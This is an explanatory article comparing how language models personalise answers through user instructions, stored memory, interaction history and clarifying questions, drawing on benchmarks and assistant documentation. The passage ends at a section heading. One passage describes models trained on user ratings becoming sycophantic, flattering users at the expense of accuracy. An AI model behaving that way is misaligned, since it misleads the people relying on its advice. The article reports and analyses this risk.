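# Instructions, interaction history and clarifying questions in personalising language models

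## What personalising a language model means and what is in dispute

Personalising a language model means making it answer the same request differently for different people. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a written prompt. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as the process by which a system accumulates a user's preferences and builds them into its decisions. Search engines, advertisers and online shops have long done something similar, but they mostly choose among existing items. A language model writes each answer afresh, so it can also vary the content, depth and tone.

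*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example request "What's your view on genetic editing technology?" One user wants technical detail and frank uncertainty. The best answer for her discusses how well CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, treats diseases caused by a single gene, what it might alter by accident, and what happens if the changes pass to later generations. Another user wants the practical implications in everyday words. The better answer for him compares gene editing to an eraser that fixes mistakes in a recipe, and adds that doctors have helped some patients and are still testing for safety. Either answer could be accurate and harmless and still fail the other user. The request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several goals or preferences that call for different answers.

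### Finding out which user is asking

The simplest way to personalise a language model's answers is for the user to say what they want. A single-turn instruction does this within one message, as in "Explain gene editing to a biologist, with figures", and carries nothing over from earlier conversations. Someone who always wants figures can instead write a standing instruction once, and the system shows it to the model in every later conversation. This saves repetition, but the user has to write it before knowing what the later requests will be, and "Always include figures" suits a question about gene editing but may spoil a bedtime story.

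The model could also work from interaction history, meaning records of a user's earlier conversations, choices, ratings, edits or purchases. Guan and colleagues give an invented example. A user complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical. He then prefers practical travel tips for Japan to an account of its regions and history, and usable public-speaking techniques to a passage on Greek rhetoric. When he asks for the best way to understand blockchain, the system infers that he would rather have it explained as a shared digital notebook than in terms of distributed ledgers and hashing. The example also includes a user profile, which is a short description of a user that a system or researcher writes from a survey or from interaction history. This user's profile lists an MBA and five years in consulting. All the evidence in the example supports the same conclusion,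 which makes the inference look easier than it would be with a real person's records.

Memory is what a system stores from interaction history and makes available to the model later. Developers can put memory into the prompt or use it to change the model itself, and the choice affects what the model can learn from it.

The model can also ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants before it answers or acts, such as "Do you want the science, or a plain overview?" The reply is about the present request, so the model does not have to guess from old evidence, but the user has to use a turn of the conversation to answer.

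These sources provide evidence of stated preferences, which are what a person says they want, and revealed preferences, which are what the person's choices or ratings suggest they want. Instructions and replies to questions are stated preferences. Interaction history usually contains both kinds. For example, the blockchain user stated a preference when he complained about theory and revealed one when he chose between two sets of travel tips. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between explicit and implicit preferences, and note that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse. This scarcity is a large part of why developers use behaviour.

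### Preferences, facts and the goal of the task

Information about a user may be a preference, such as a liking for concise answers, or a fact, such as the user's profession. Both differ from the goal of the current task, which is what the user wants to get done with this request.

Google's undated help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, mixes the first two in its examples. It suggests that users save "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". The model can apply the recipe preference almost as written, but it has to work out when the lack of a car is relevant. It matters for a weekend trip, perhaps for where to buy furniture, and not for gene editing. Another of Google's examples is a user who is an English teacher. If she asks about gene editing, she may be preparing a lesson on *Frankenstein*, or her brother may have an inherited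 disease. Her profession makes the lesson somewhat more likely, but it is a poor reason to rule out the disease.

Xu and colleagues separate historical data, which is available before a task begins and describes fairly stable characteristics, from interaction data, which arises during the task and reflects what the user wants then. They also distinguish behavioural preferences, such as tone and style of reasoning, from topical ones, such as interests and opinions. Behavioural preferences are often stable across tasks, while topical ones vary more with context. If that is right, last month's conversations should help more in predicting how someone likes things explained than why they are asking today.

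Even preferences about style can change with the situation. Guan and colleagues point out that the same person may want a professional manner in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual talk. They add that most existing studies still treat explicit preferences as constant, because modelling the variation is complex.

### How current assistants combine instructions and memory

The main consumer assistants already use both standing instructions and memory. Their makers revise these features often, so each description below has a date unless the maker's page is undated.

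In ChatGPT, standing instructions are called custom instructions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, as of about mid-August 2026, they take effect immediately in all chats. Users of the Free and Go plans can save up to 1,500 characters, and users of the other plans 5,000. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, in a version from about late October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for memory, depending on the user's plan and region. Saved memories are details that the user asks ChatGPT to keep or that ChatGPT saves as useful. The system looks for relevant context only when that seems likely to improve the answer. An undated companion page, OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

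Claude has an equivalent account-wide setting. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* distinguished between instructions for all conversations, instructions for a single project, and "styles", which govern the tone and format of replies. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that on 10 July 2026 Claude's memory changed from a daily summary to individual entries, which Claude reads and updates during conversations. On 25 August 2026 Anthropic made the entries editable by topic and shared them with Cowork, its mode for longer tasks. Anthropic's announcement of that change, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the example of an update for the user's manager, which Claude can draft because it has stored who the manager is and how she likes updates written. By default, the system does not store sensitive topics such as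 health or religious beliefs.

Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their past chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which describes the August 2026 version, these searches use retrieval. The system selects some stored records, usually by their similarity to the current request, and adds them to the prompt.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026; privacy answers last updated 26 October) describes instructions that Google keeps until the user deletes them, and a Memory feature that uses past chats to generate "personalised insights". Eligible users can view and correct a summary of what the system has stored. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported on 10 November that the summary sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences.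 Google officially limits the summary to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. According to Google's undated product page *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines whether custom instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with a given prompt.

A standing instruction is meant to apply throughout, while the system usually uses remembered material only when it judges it relevant. The user sees only part of that judgement. ChatGPT can list sources beneath a personalised reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. The memory pages from OpenAI and Anthropic give no rule for when the assistant should ask a clarifying question instead of relying on what it has stored.

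### The question in dispute

Hardly anyone doubts that information about a user can help a language model answer a request. The dispute is over how much the answer improves with more of this information, and what the drawbacks are.

Guan and colleagues describe a user by a weight between −1 and 1 on each of several dimensions, such as technical detail. They score an answer by rating it on the same dimensions, multiplying each rating by the user's weight, and adding up the products. As an invented example, suppose a technical answer to the gene-editing question rates 1 for technical detail and 0 for plainness, and a plain answer rates 0 and 1. The first user's weights for these dimensions are 0.8 and 0.2, and the second user's are −0.2 and 0.8. The technical answer scores 0.8 for the first user and −0.2 for the second, an average of 0.3. The plain answer scores 0.2 and 0.8, an average of 0.5.

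If both users are equally common and the model cannot tell them apart, its best policy is to give everyone the plain answer. A pooled model is in roughly this position, because developers fit it to many people's data and it receives no information about the individual user. Developers commonly produce such models by preference fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights (its internal numerical settings) so that it favours responses people chose over ones they rejected. When the choices come from many people, this training shifts the model towards responses that suit them on average.

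Knowing which user is asking would add 0.6 for the first user and nothing for the second, an average of 0.3. A clarifying question is not worth asking if the time and irritation it causes each user outweigh that 0.3. Memory reduces privacy and requires work to keep records correct, and instructions take the user effort to write.

How much a user's history adds depends on what the request already says. If the first user had written "with figures, for a biologist", the request would have been enough for the model to choose the technical answer, and her history would have added nothing to that choice. An experiment that compares history with a bare request can therefore report a large gain that would be smaller if the request were well written.

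The calculation also assumes that the model uses what it learns sensibly. An ideal reasoner could ignore irrelevant information, but a language model may not. Over-personalisation is the use of information about a user where it is irrelevant, repetitive, intrusive or misleading, and it can make the gain negative. Woodward (2026) warned of over-personalisation in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, when Google launched the feature in January, but used the term more narrowly, for connections that the model draws between unrelated topics.

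### Why "enough" has no single answer

How much information an assistant needs about the user depends partly on the task. Converting 40 miles into kilometres requires none. A request for lunch suggestions leaves nearly everything unspecified, and a draft for the user's manager may need a fact that general knowledge of people can't supply. The need also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A user can ask for a rewrite if an explanation is pitched at the wrong level, but an assistant that books the wrong flight has already spent money, so asking a question first is more worthwhile.

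Whether personalisation works depends on what counts as success. Researchers can test whether a system predicts a user's choice, such as which of two answers the user will pick. They can test whether the answer pleases the user, usually by asking for a rating. They can also test whether the answer serves the user's goal, which is harder because someone has to establish what the goal was and whether the answer advanced it.

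These measures can give different results for the same system. Woodward describes a man whose photo library holds hundreds of pictures of him at a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. A system that used the photos to predict another Saturday at the course would probably be right, but if it also planned him a golfing holiday, it would have misunderstood why he goes.

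A response can also please users without serving them. A user with a weak business plan may rate praise above criticism, and a model that learns from such ratings can become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Guan and colleagues try to limit this by ranking helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness above personal preference, so that personalisation operates only within those limits. Their own examples show how hard these limits are to apply. When users ask what happens after death, the preferred answer for one describes the end of brain activity, while the preferred answer for another offers biblical assurance of eternal life. Each answer would probably please its reader, but whether it serves them depends on whether they wanted comfort or information, which the wording of the question does not make clear.

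Some experiments use simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. A simulated user's approval is evidence about real people only to the extent that the model behaves as they do.

There are three competing views on how an assistant should get the information it needs. Advocates of instructions argue that a capable model needs little more than a clear request, plus a standing instruction for whatever stays the same from one request to the next. Advocates of interaction history reply that people leave out much of what they want, and that a model can learn it from what they have said and done before. Advocates of clarifying questions argue that when a request leaves the answer open, the model should ask the user before answering.

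## The case for relying on what the user says

Advocates of relying on instructions claim that what a person says when asking is better evidence of what they want now than anything a system can infer from their past. One message doesn't have to tell the model everything about the user, because the user can say more if it falls short. The request is also the most recent evidence available, and the user wrote it deliberately to get a particular answer and can see and correct it. If the model can follow detailed instructions, it needs little else.

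### Recent and deliberate evidence

People's preferences change, sometimes quickly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named an event they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated each preference on a seven-point scale before and after the event. After 17.5% of the 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Preferences probably change less in an ordinary fortnight, because participants chose ones they thought the event might affect.

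A model that relies on history can miss such a change. The same researchers generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick the answer that suits her now from five options. One of the four wrong options fits her old preference. If a model's errors were spread evenly across those four, 25% of them would match the old preference. The share was higher for all 25 models, though only 29.2% on average.

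For 200 of these questions, the researchers added one sentence in which the user states the change. Accuracy rose by 22 points to about 49% for GPT-6 Astra, and by 11 points to about 69% for Gemini 4 Argon. This sentence helped both models more than the records had.

*TEPA* (2026) reports a larger effect in a test where new feedback reversed stored preferences. After a full reversal, a system that kept every old entry in memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one with no memory. TEPA's method, which withdraws outdated entries, did about as well overall as the system with no memory.

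Recency is a stronger reason to rely on single-turn instructions than on standing ones. A standing instruction from January is as old as any other record from January, so a better reason to rely on it is that the user wrote it on purpose. People write instructions to direct the assistant, whereas their behaviour has many causes, as with the father whose golf photographs were really about his son. *Always-On Agents* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, distinguishes facts, which an agent reasons about, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. If a system infers a preference and stores it, later answers can therefore follow an instruction that the user never gave.

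OpenAI's rules for its models reflect a similar view. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the second version of the rules, the platform's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Within each level, explicit instructions outrank implicit ones, and later instructions outrank earlier ones only if that doesn't settle the conflict. Under this ordering, a user who once wrote "keep answers short" should keep getting short answers until they say otherwise, even if their recent follow-up questions suggest that they want more detail.

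### Control and privacy

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, argue for giving users control over recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. These systems often represent a user as a list of numbers that the user can't interpret. The researchers propose replacing the list with a short description in ordinary language that the user can edit, and requiring the system to rely only on that description.

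In their invented example, a user has given bad ratings to *The Hangover* and other films. The system concludes that the user dislikes romantic comedies, and its suggestions include *The Waterboy*. The user corrects the description, explaining that the problem is films about drunkenness and young people's antics, and that more refined romantic comedies are fine. The new suggestions include *Roman Holiday*. The original rating of *The Hangover* was consistent with both explanations, and the user could say which was right. Users can also add aspirations that their past behaviour does not reflect, such as wanting to watch more documentaries.

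The description in this proposal may itself come from behaviour, so users need not write it from scratch, but the argument is that they should have the final say over it. A longer description captures more but takes more effort to check. Any loss of accuracy seems small, since *SteerEval* (2026) notes that most studies find such recommenders about as accurate as existing systems, or sometimes more accurate.

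Correcting an assistant's memory can take more than editing a sentence. According to OpenAI, "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT reduces references to a piece of information but leaves its source in place, and deleting information from the memory summary does not delete the past chats.

Instructions also let users decide what to disclose. Someone with diabetes can ask for recipes without added sugar and leave out the diagnosis. Users have less control when the system chooses what to remember. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. They found no request to save anything for 96% of the entries, although they searched for phrases such as "remember" and could have missed less direct requests. By their count, 28% of entries contained personal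 data and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Most entries (84%) reflected what the user had said, so accurate memories that people did not ask the system to keep are a bigger worry than false ones.

The privacy advantage of instructions is that users choose what goes into them. The company that runs the assistant still receives what they write. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says the company may use what people provide to improve its models, unless they turn this off.

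### Training models to follow written preferences

For this approach to work, models must use the preferences that users write down. These preferences can go in the system message, which comes before the user's request and sets out how the model should respond. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, found in early experiments that open-source models could not adapt to preferences written there. They suspected that developers had trained these models with generic system messages such as "You are a helpful assistant", so the models had never learned to treat the message as informative.

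They addressed this by training on a wide variety of system messages. They took 66,000 requests from existing datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo write three sets of preferences for each, covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to suit it. For a request to compare the lengths of two strings in Python, for example, one system message describes a reader who knows basic programming and wants to see several solutions. The researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on the resulting examples, about 197,000 in all, and called the trained model Janus.

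The researchers tested Janus on 921 combinations of request and system message that it had not seen. In 66.4% of comparisons, human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's. GPT-4 Turbo also scored the answers out of 5. A version of the model trained on generally helpful answers, with no system messages, scored 3.88. Training on the varied answers without their system messages raised this to 4.01, and including the messages raised it to 4.17. Spelling out the preferences therefore accounted for a little over half of the gain. However, Janus's score fell only slightly when the researchers removed the system messages from the test, so the scores probably reflect the answers' general quality as well as their fit to the stated preferences.

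Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, class Janus as a "steerable" model, meaning that one model adapts to whatever preferences it receives, so the developer does not have to train and store separate parameters for each person. The drawback, they note, is that such methods often depend on users to supply the preferences.

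A user does not have to repeat a standing instruction, and the instruction can specify when it applies. Lee and colleagues give the example of asking for visual aids in maths problems, which would not affect a bedtime story.

### When a model ignores a stated preference

One objection to relying on stated preferences is that the model may later ignore them. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the PrefEval benchmark to measure this, and describe it in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, chosen so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers separated the preference from the question with unrelated exchanges from real conversations with chatbots.

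Each preference appears in three forms. In the first, the explicit form, the user states it in one sentence. In the second, the assistant offers several options and the user's choice reveals it. In the third, the user hints at it during a conversation of four to eight turns that is mainly about something else. (A turn is one user message and the reply.) Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged whether the answers respected the preference. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements and found errors in 5%.

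Even with explicit preferences, accuracy across six models fell from roughly 80% to below 30% once five turns separated the preference from the question, and was close to zero between 30 and 300 turns. The researchers also tested three stronger models on questions about restaurants for travellers, with and without a reminder to consider the user's earlier preference that did not repeat the preference itself.

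| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder's success at 10 turns suggests that the models could often find the preference but did not use it unless reminded. At 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process), two of the models failed even with the reminder, while o1-preview almost always succeeded. Retrieving the most relevant earlier exchanges also helped most models. The two indirect forms were generally harder than the explicit one, so the problem remains when the history contains only hints.

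These models are now old. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 newer and older systems, using 1,000 preferences from 50 simulated people. It tested each preference in two ways. In one, the user asks about it directly, for instance, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the other, the user asks for something the preference should affect, such as a location and packing list for a spring picnic. To pass the second test, an answer had to take more account of the preference than the same model's answer without the user's history.

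When users stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. Newer models are therefore much better at using what users tell them, but they still often fail to apply preferences they can recall. Both models did worse with preferences that came up only in passing, such as one suggested by a mention of sneezing in an email the user wanted polished. GPT-4o recalled 37.2% of these and acted on 22.7%, while Gemini recalled 56.1% and acted on 37.6%.

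Feng and colleagues also looked for the source of the failures. They took 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini could recall a preference but did not act on it when using Mem0, a memory system that extracts individual facts from conversations. They first gave the model the original conversation and, if that failed, stated the preference in plain words. Among the 273 cases where the user had stated the preference explicitly, the original conversation was enough in 48.7%, so retrieval had caused those failures. The plain statement fixed another 34.8%, and the model still ignored the preference in the remaining 16.5%.

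Standing instructions would probably have prevented most of these failures, because they give the model the preference in plain words every time. That matters most for health, where the systems were least likely to act on what they remembered. A user with a peanut allergy would do better to put it in a standing instruction than to trust the assistant to apply it from an earlier chat.

Another recent benchmark, *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5 followed direct statements best and did worse as users expressed their preferences less directly. Its performance also declined as conversations grew, but the researchers measured this only for preferences that users revealed gradually through their experiences. In a smaller test with direct statements and 142,000 tokens of context, Qwen3-235B scored about 4.5 out of 5 for awareness of the preference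 with either retrieval or Mem0.

All these benchmarks reward a model for applying the user's preference. Xu et al. point out that no current preference benchmark gives credit for correctly ignoring a preference that no longer holds. A model could therefore improve its score by applying old instructions too rigidly.

### Long and many-sided instructions

A related objection is that models lose track when an instruction tries to cover every side of a person's preferences. The evidence suggests that this problem is real but shrinking. *CAPITU* (2026) tested models in Brazilian Portuguese on instructions that accumulated over three turns. Gemini 3 Pro followed all of them in 95% of conversations and GPT-5 in 90%, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 73%. Some open-weight models deteriorated sharply; Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 92% on the first turn to 68% on the third.

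Adding preferences does not always make each one harder to follow. Zhao and colleagues spread unrelated preferences through a conversation and found that Claude 3 Sonnet, with a reminder, followed the first one better as more were added. They suggest that several preferences together draw more of the model's attention to what the user wants. A contradictory preference earlier in the conversation did not reduce adherence to the later one. But they tested adherence to only one preference at a time. Balancing several preferences in one answer, such as when a user wants it to be brief, thorough and suitable for a beginner, is harder to do and to score.

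### Which failures count against instructions

Suppose a user writes "vegetarian recipes only" and the assistant suggests roast chicken. The user stated the preference, but the model didn't follow it. Learning from history would not fix this, because a model can also ignore a preference that a memory system has inferred and added to the prompt. Better models and better placement of the preference in the prompt would help in both cases. Until then, such failures limit how well instructions work in practice, but they are no reason to think the user needed to provide more information.

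Now suppose the assistant suggests a vegetarian lasagne that takes two hours, on a weeknight when the user has 30 minutes. The assistant followed the instruction, but the user hadn't mentioned everything they wanted. This failure does count against relying on what users say, because past behaviour or a clarifying question might have supplied the missing information. The new chief executive, who never told the assistant that she now wanted direct advice, is a similar case.

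Advocates of instructions can reply that the user will see the lasagne recipe and add "under half an hour". That takes one more message, and the user could put the time limit in a standing instruction for weeknights. This works only if people can identify what was missing and are willing to make the effort to say it. PrefEval and *Know It, Act on It* cannot test either condition, because the researchers wrote conversations to express preferences they already knew, so the user's statement in the explicit versions was complete by design.

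## The case for learning from a user's history

Advocates of learning from interaction history doubt that users will notice what their requests lack and take the trouble to add it. People leave out what they take for granted, find it tedious to repeat themselves, and discover some preferences only when they see an answer they don't like. Their past conversations may contain the missing information, and using them requires no extra effort from the user.

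### What users leave unsaid

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, argue that most people treat chatbots as tools and seldom tell them about themselves. Someone may still reveal a food preference incidentally, by asking for help polishing an email that mentions where they like to eat.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this view in *PersonalLLM*, complaining that standard models need "tedious re-prompting" in every session. They added that some differences in taste come from aspects of personality that are hard to explain, so even a patient user might fail to write them down.

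Their benchmark has 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong models. To simulate users, they took ten reward models (models that score answers as people might) and gave each user a different random weighting of the ten scores. They then showed a small model, Llama 3 8B, one, three or five similar prompts from a user's past, with the answers that user liked best. This raised the user's scores for the model's new answers. But the scores also rose when the researchers showed the model the user's least favourite answers labelled as favourites. All eight answers came from stronger models, so part of the gain came from seeing good examples of any kind. The researchers also assumed that re-prompting is tedious, without measuring it.

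Users show other preferences through how they react to answers. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who never writes "I prefer derivations before intuition" but repeatedly asks for the missing steps. They note that the way people phrase requests is a poorer guide, since someone who asks a terse question may not want a terse answer.

### Learning from follow-up messages

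Such reactions are common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user was trying again and giving feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?" Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. Many of these presumably correct mistakes that would annoy anyone, so the figures overstate how often users reveal something personal.

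The same researchers summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. They classed 50% as preferring expansive answers and 36% as preferring concise ones, so a pooled model that favours long answers would disappoint about a third of these users.

To learn from the feedback, they had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Another model, o3, judged whether Llama's answers suited the user better than ChatGPT's original answers did. Before this training, Llama won 38.2% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised this to 52.5%, and using the feedback raised it to 54.6%. Adding a profile of the user to the prompt as well raised it to 62.5%. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from training on rewrites made without the feedback.

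The feedback was also noisy. When the researchers did not filter out poor rewrites, the gain in their overall user evaluation was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' feedback helped with short questions written by researchers but not with longer and more complex ones.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a user's follow-up without rewriting the answer. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of its own answer, first without the complaint and then with it. The training signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of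 the second probability to the first. The complaint makes the words after "YES" less probable, so their signal is negative and training makes the model less likely to add them next time. If the user instead moves on to an unrelated arithmetic problem, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers tried this with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in over 95%, which matched the result for a model with the user's preferences written in its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. The same language model played the user and judged the results, and its complaints were presumably more consistent than a person's would be.

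### Retrieving records into the prompt

The most direct way to use a user's history is to include some of it in the model's prompt. *LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, is an early benchmark for this, with seven tasks such as choosing which paper a researcher will cite or writing an email's subject line. Their system searches the user's records with the new request and retrieves the few that match best. Retrieval improved the average result by 23.5% for a small model fine-tuned for the tasks and by 12.2% for a larger model used without fine-tuning.

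In the email task, choosing a relevant past email contributed much more to the gain than choosing one by the same user. The score measures how many words the model's subject line shares with the one the user wrote. It was 0.379 with no past emails and 0.473 with a random email from anyone in the dataset, which presumably taught the model what subject lines look like. Using a random email by the same user raised the score only slightly further, to 0.486. Choosing the user's email by its similarity to the new one raised it to 0.586.

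Researchers still use LaMP. *Less Is Personal* (2026), for example, tested Qwen3.5-9B on six of its tasks. But on most of these tasks, a model scores well by predicting or imitating what the user wrote, which may differ from what the user wants to read. A journalist who likes puns in her headlines may not want them in an explanation of her tax bill.

### Summarising records into a profile

Retrieval can miss a preference that shows only faintly in any one record, but a summary can combine evidence from several records. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read people's demographic details, descriptions of what they wanted from AI, and past conversations with ratings. GPT-4o then wrote a short profile of each person, which the researchers put in the system message. Developers can also use retrieval and summaries together, as in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for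 Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023).

Jiang and colleagues trained a model to keep such a profile up to date. The model reads the history in chunks and, after each one, rewrites its summary using only that chunk and the previous summary, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. It has to predict which details will matter without seeing the user's later questions. Training rewards it when the final summary leads to a suitable answer.

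The simulated users in this test mostly revealed their preferences indirectly. Each question had four reasonable answers, but only one suited the user. OpenAI models up to GPT-5 chose that answer 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached 53% after training to reason over the full history, and 55% with only the summary. Inferring preferences is therefore partly a skill that models can learn, although the small model had the advantage of training on the same kind of data.

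A profile in ordinary language also gives users something they can read and correct, which Radlinski and colleagues wanted from recommender systems.

### Learning parameters for each user

Some preferences may be hard to summarise in words at all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proposed storing them as numbers that the model learns from the user's choices. Their method, P-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference fine-tuning. Each training record consists of a prompt x, the answer y₁ that the user chose, the answer y₂ that they rejected, and the user's identity u. For each record, the method calculates a margin:

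m(u) = β log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here π(y₁ | x, u) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the chosen answer, given the prompt and the user. π₀(y₁ | x) is the probability under the starting model, which stays fixed and has no information about who the user is. The first half of the formula measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen answer, and the second half does the same for the rejected one. The margin is positive when training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. β is a positive number, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

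Training then minimises the average of this loss over all records:

loss = −[α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))]

The function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m) converts a margin m into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the user would choose y₁. The loss is small when the model gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The second term repeats the calculation with a generic user, u₀, in place of the person's identity, so that the model also learns what people generally prefer. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers used 0.5 in their simulated tests. The full version can also include a written description of the user, which stays in both terms.

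Suppose two users see the same pair of answers and choose differently. Ordinary DPO has one margin for both users, so the best it can do is set that margin to zero and predict 50% for each. If seven users in ten choose the longer answer, the best single prediction is 70% for everyone, and training moves the model towards long answers for the other three as well. Li and colleagues call this majority voting. P-DPO's margin depends on u, so it can be positive for one user and negative for another.

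A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. P-DPO represents each user with extra vectors of the same length (ten in the simulated tests), together called a user embedding, and places them before the prompt's vectors. The model processes them as if they were words, though they don't correspond to any. Training adjusts these vectors together with the model's weights. In one version, a user's embedding is a shared embedding plus a personal adjustment. In another, it is a weighted mixture of a few embeddings that all users share, which suits large groups of people with overlapping tastes. New users get the generic embedding until the system has data about them.

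In one test, the researchers relabelled ten annotators' comparisons of summaries so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. The researchers counted this as a success, because an empty answer is the shortest possible. A real person who keeps choosing the shorter summary still wants a summary, so the test also shows that taking revealed preferences literally can go badly wrong.

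Li and colleagues also used real ratings from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. GPT-4o, simulating the users, rated P-DPO's answers at least as good as ordinary DPO's in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons. Kirk and colleagues later tested P-DPO with 530 of the PRISM participants, who only slightly preferred it to a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

In P-DPO, the user's vectors are the same for every request. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a larger set of learned vectors for each user and combines them differently for each question. On an earlier version of PersonaMem, a model with these vectors answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for retrieval and 53.3% for reading the entire history. Once histories reached 128,000 tokens, however, reading everything did worse than the vectors. Retrieval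 was much better than the vectors at recalling facts (53% against 36%) but worse at tracking how a preference had changed (54% against 67%). This fits the idea that a fact is found in one record, while the evidence for a preference is spread over many.

### Turning revisions into a direction

UPSHIFT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also represents a user's preferences as numbers but needs no training. It uses the model's hidden states, which are internal vectors that represent the text as the model writes. For each past conversation, the method averages the hidden states over the model's first answer and over its revised answer, then subtracts the first average from the second. Averaging these differences over many conversations weakens changes specific to one topic, such as a corrected date or a new destination, and preserves changes the user keeps asking for, such as fewer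 tables and more reasoning. The result is a direction, and the system adds a small multiple of it to the hidden states when it answers a new question.

The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with the model, and the test used ten new topics. Another model played the user and judged pairs of answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For Qwen3-8B, the best setting raised the rating from 1,364 to 1,605, which implies that the higher-rated version would win about 80% of direct comparisons.

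Wang and colleagues also tried steering with directions from other users. For the same model, responses steered with the user's own direction were rated 32 to 72 points higher than those steered with another user's. They take this as evidence that the directions are specific to each user. But this advantage is much smaller than the 241-point gain over the unsteered model, although the two figures come from separate comparisons. Much of the gain may therefore reflect changes that most of these simulated users wanted.

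UPSHIFT needs access to a model's internal states, so outside developers can't use it with assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers may also have to recalculate the directions when the model changes, and users can't inspect or edit a direction as they could a written profile.

### Why more records help, and when they stop helping

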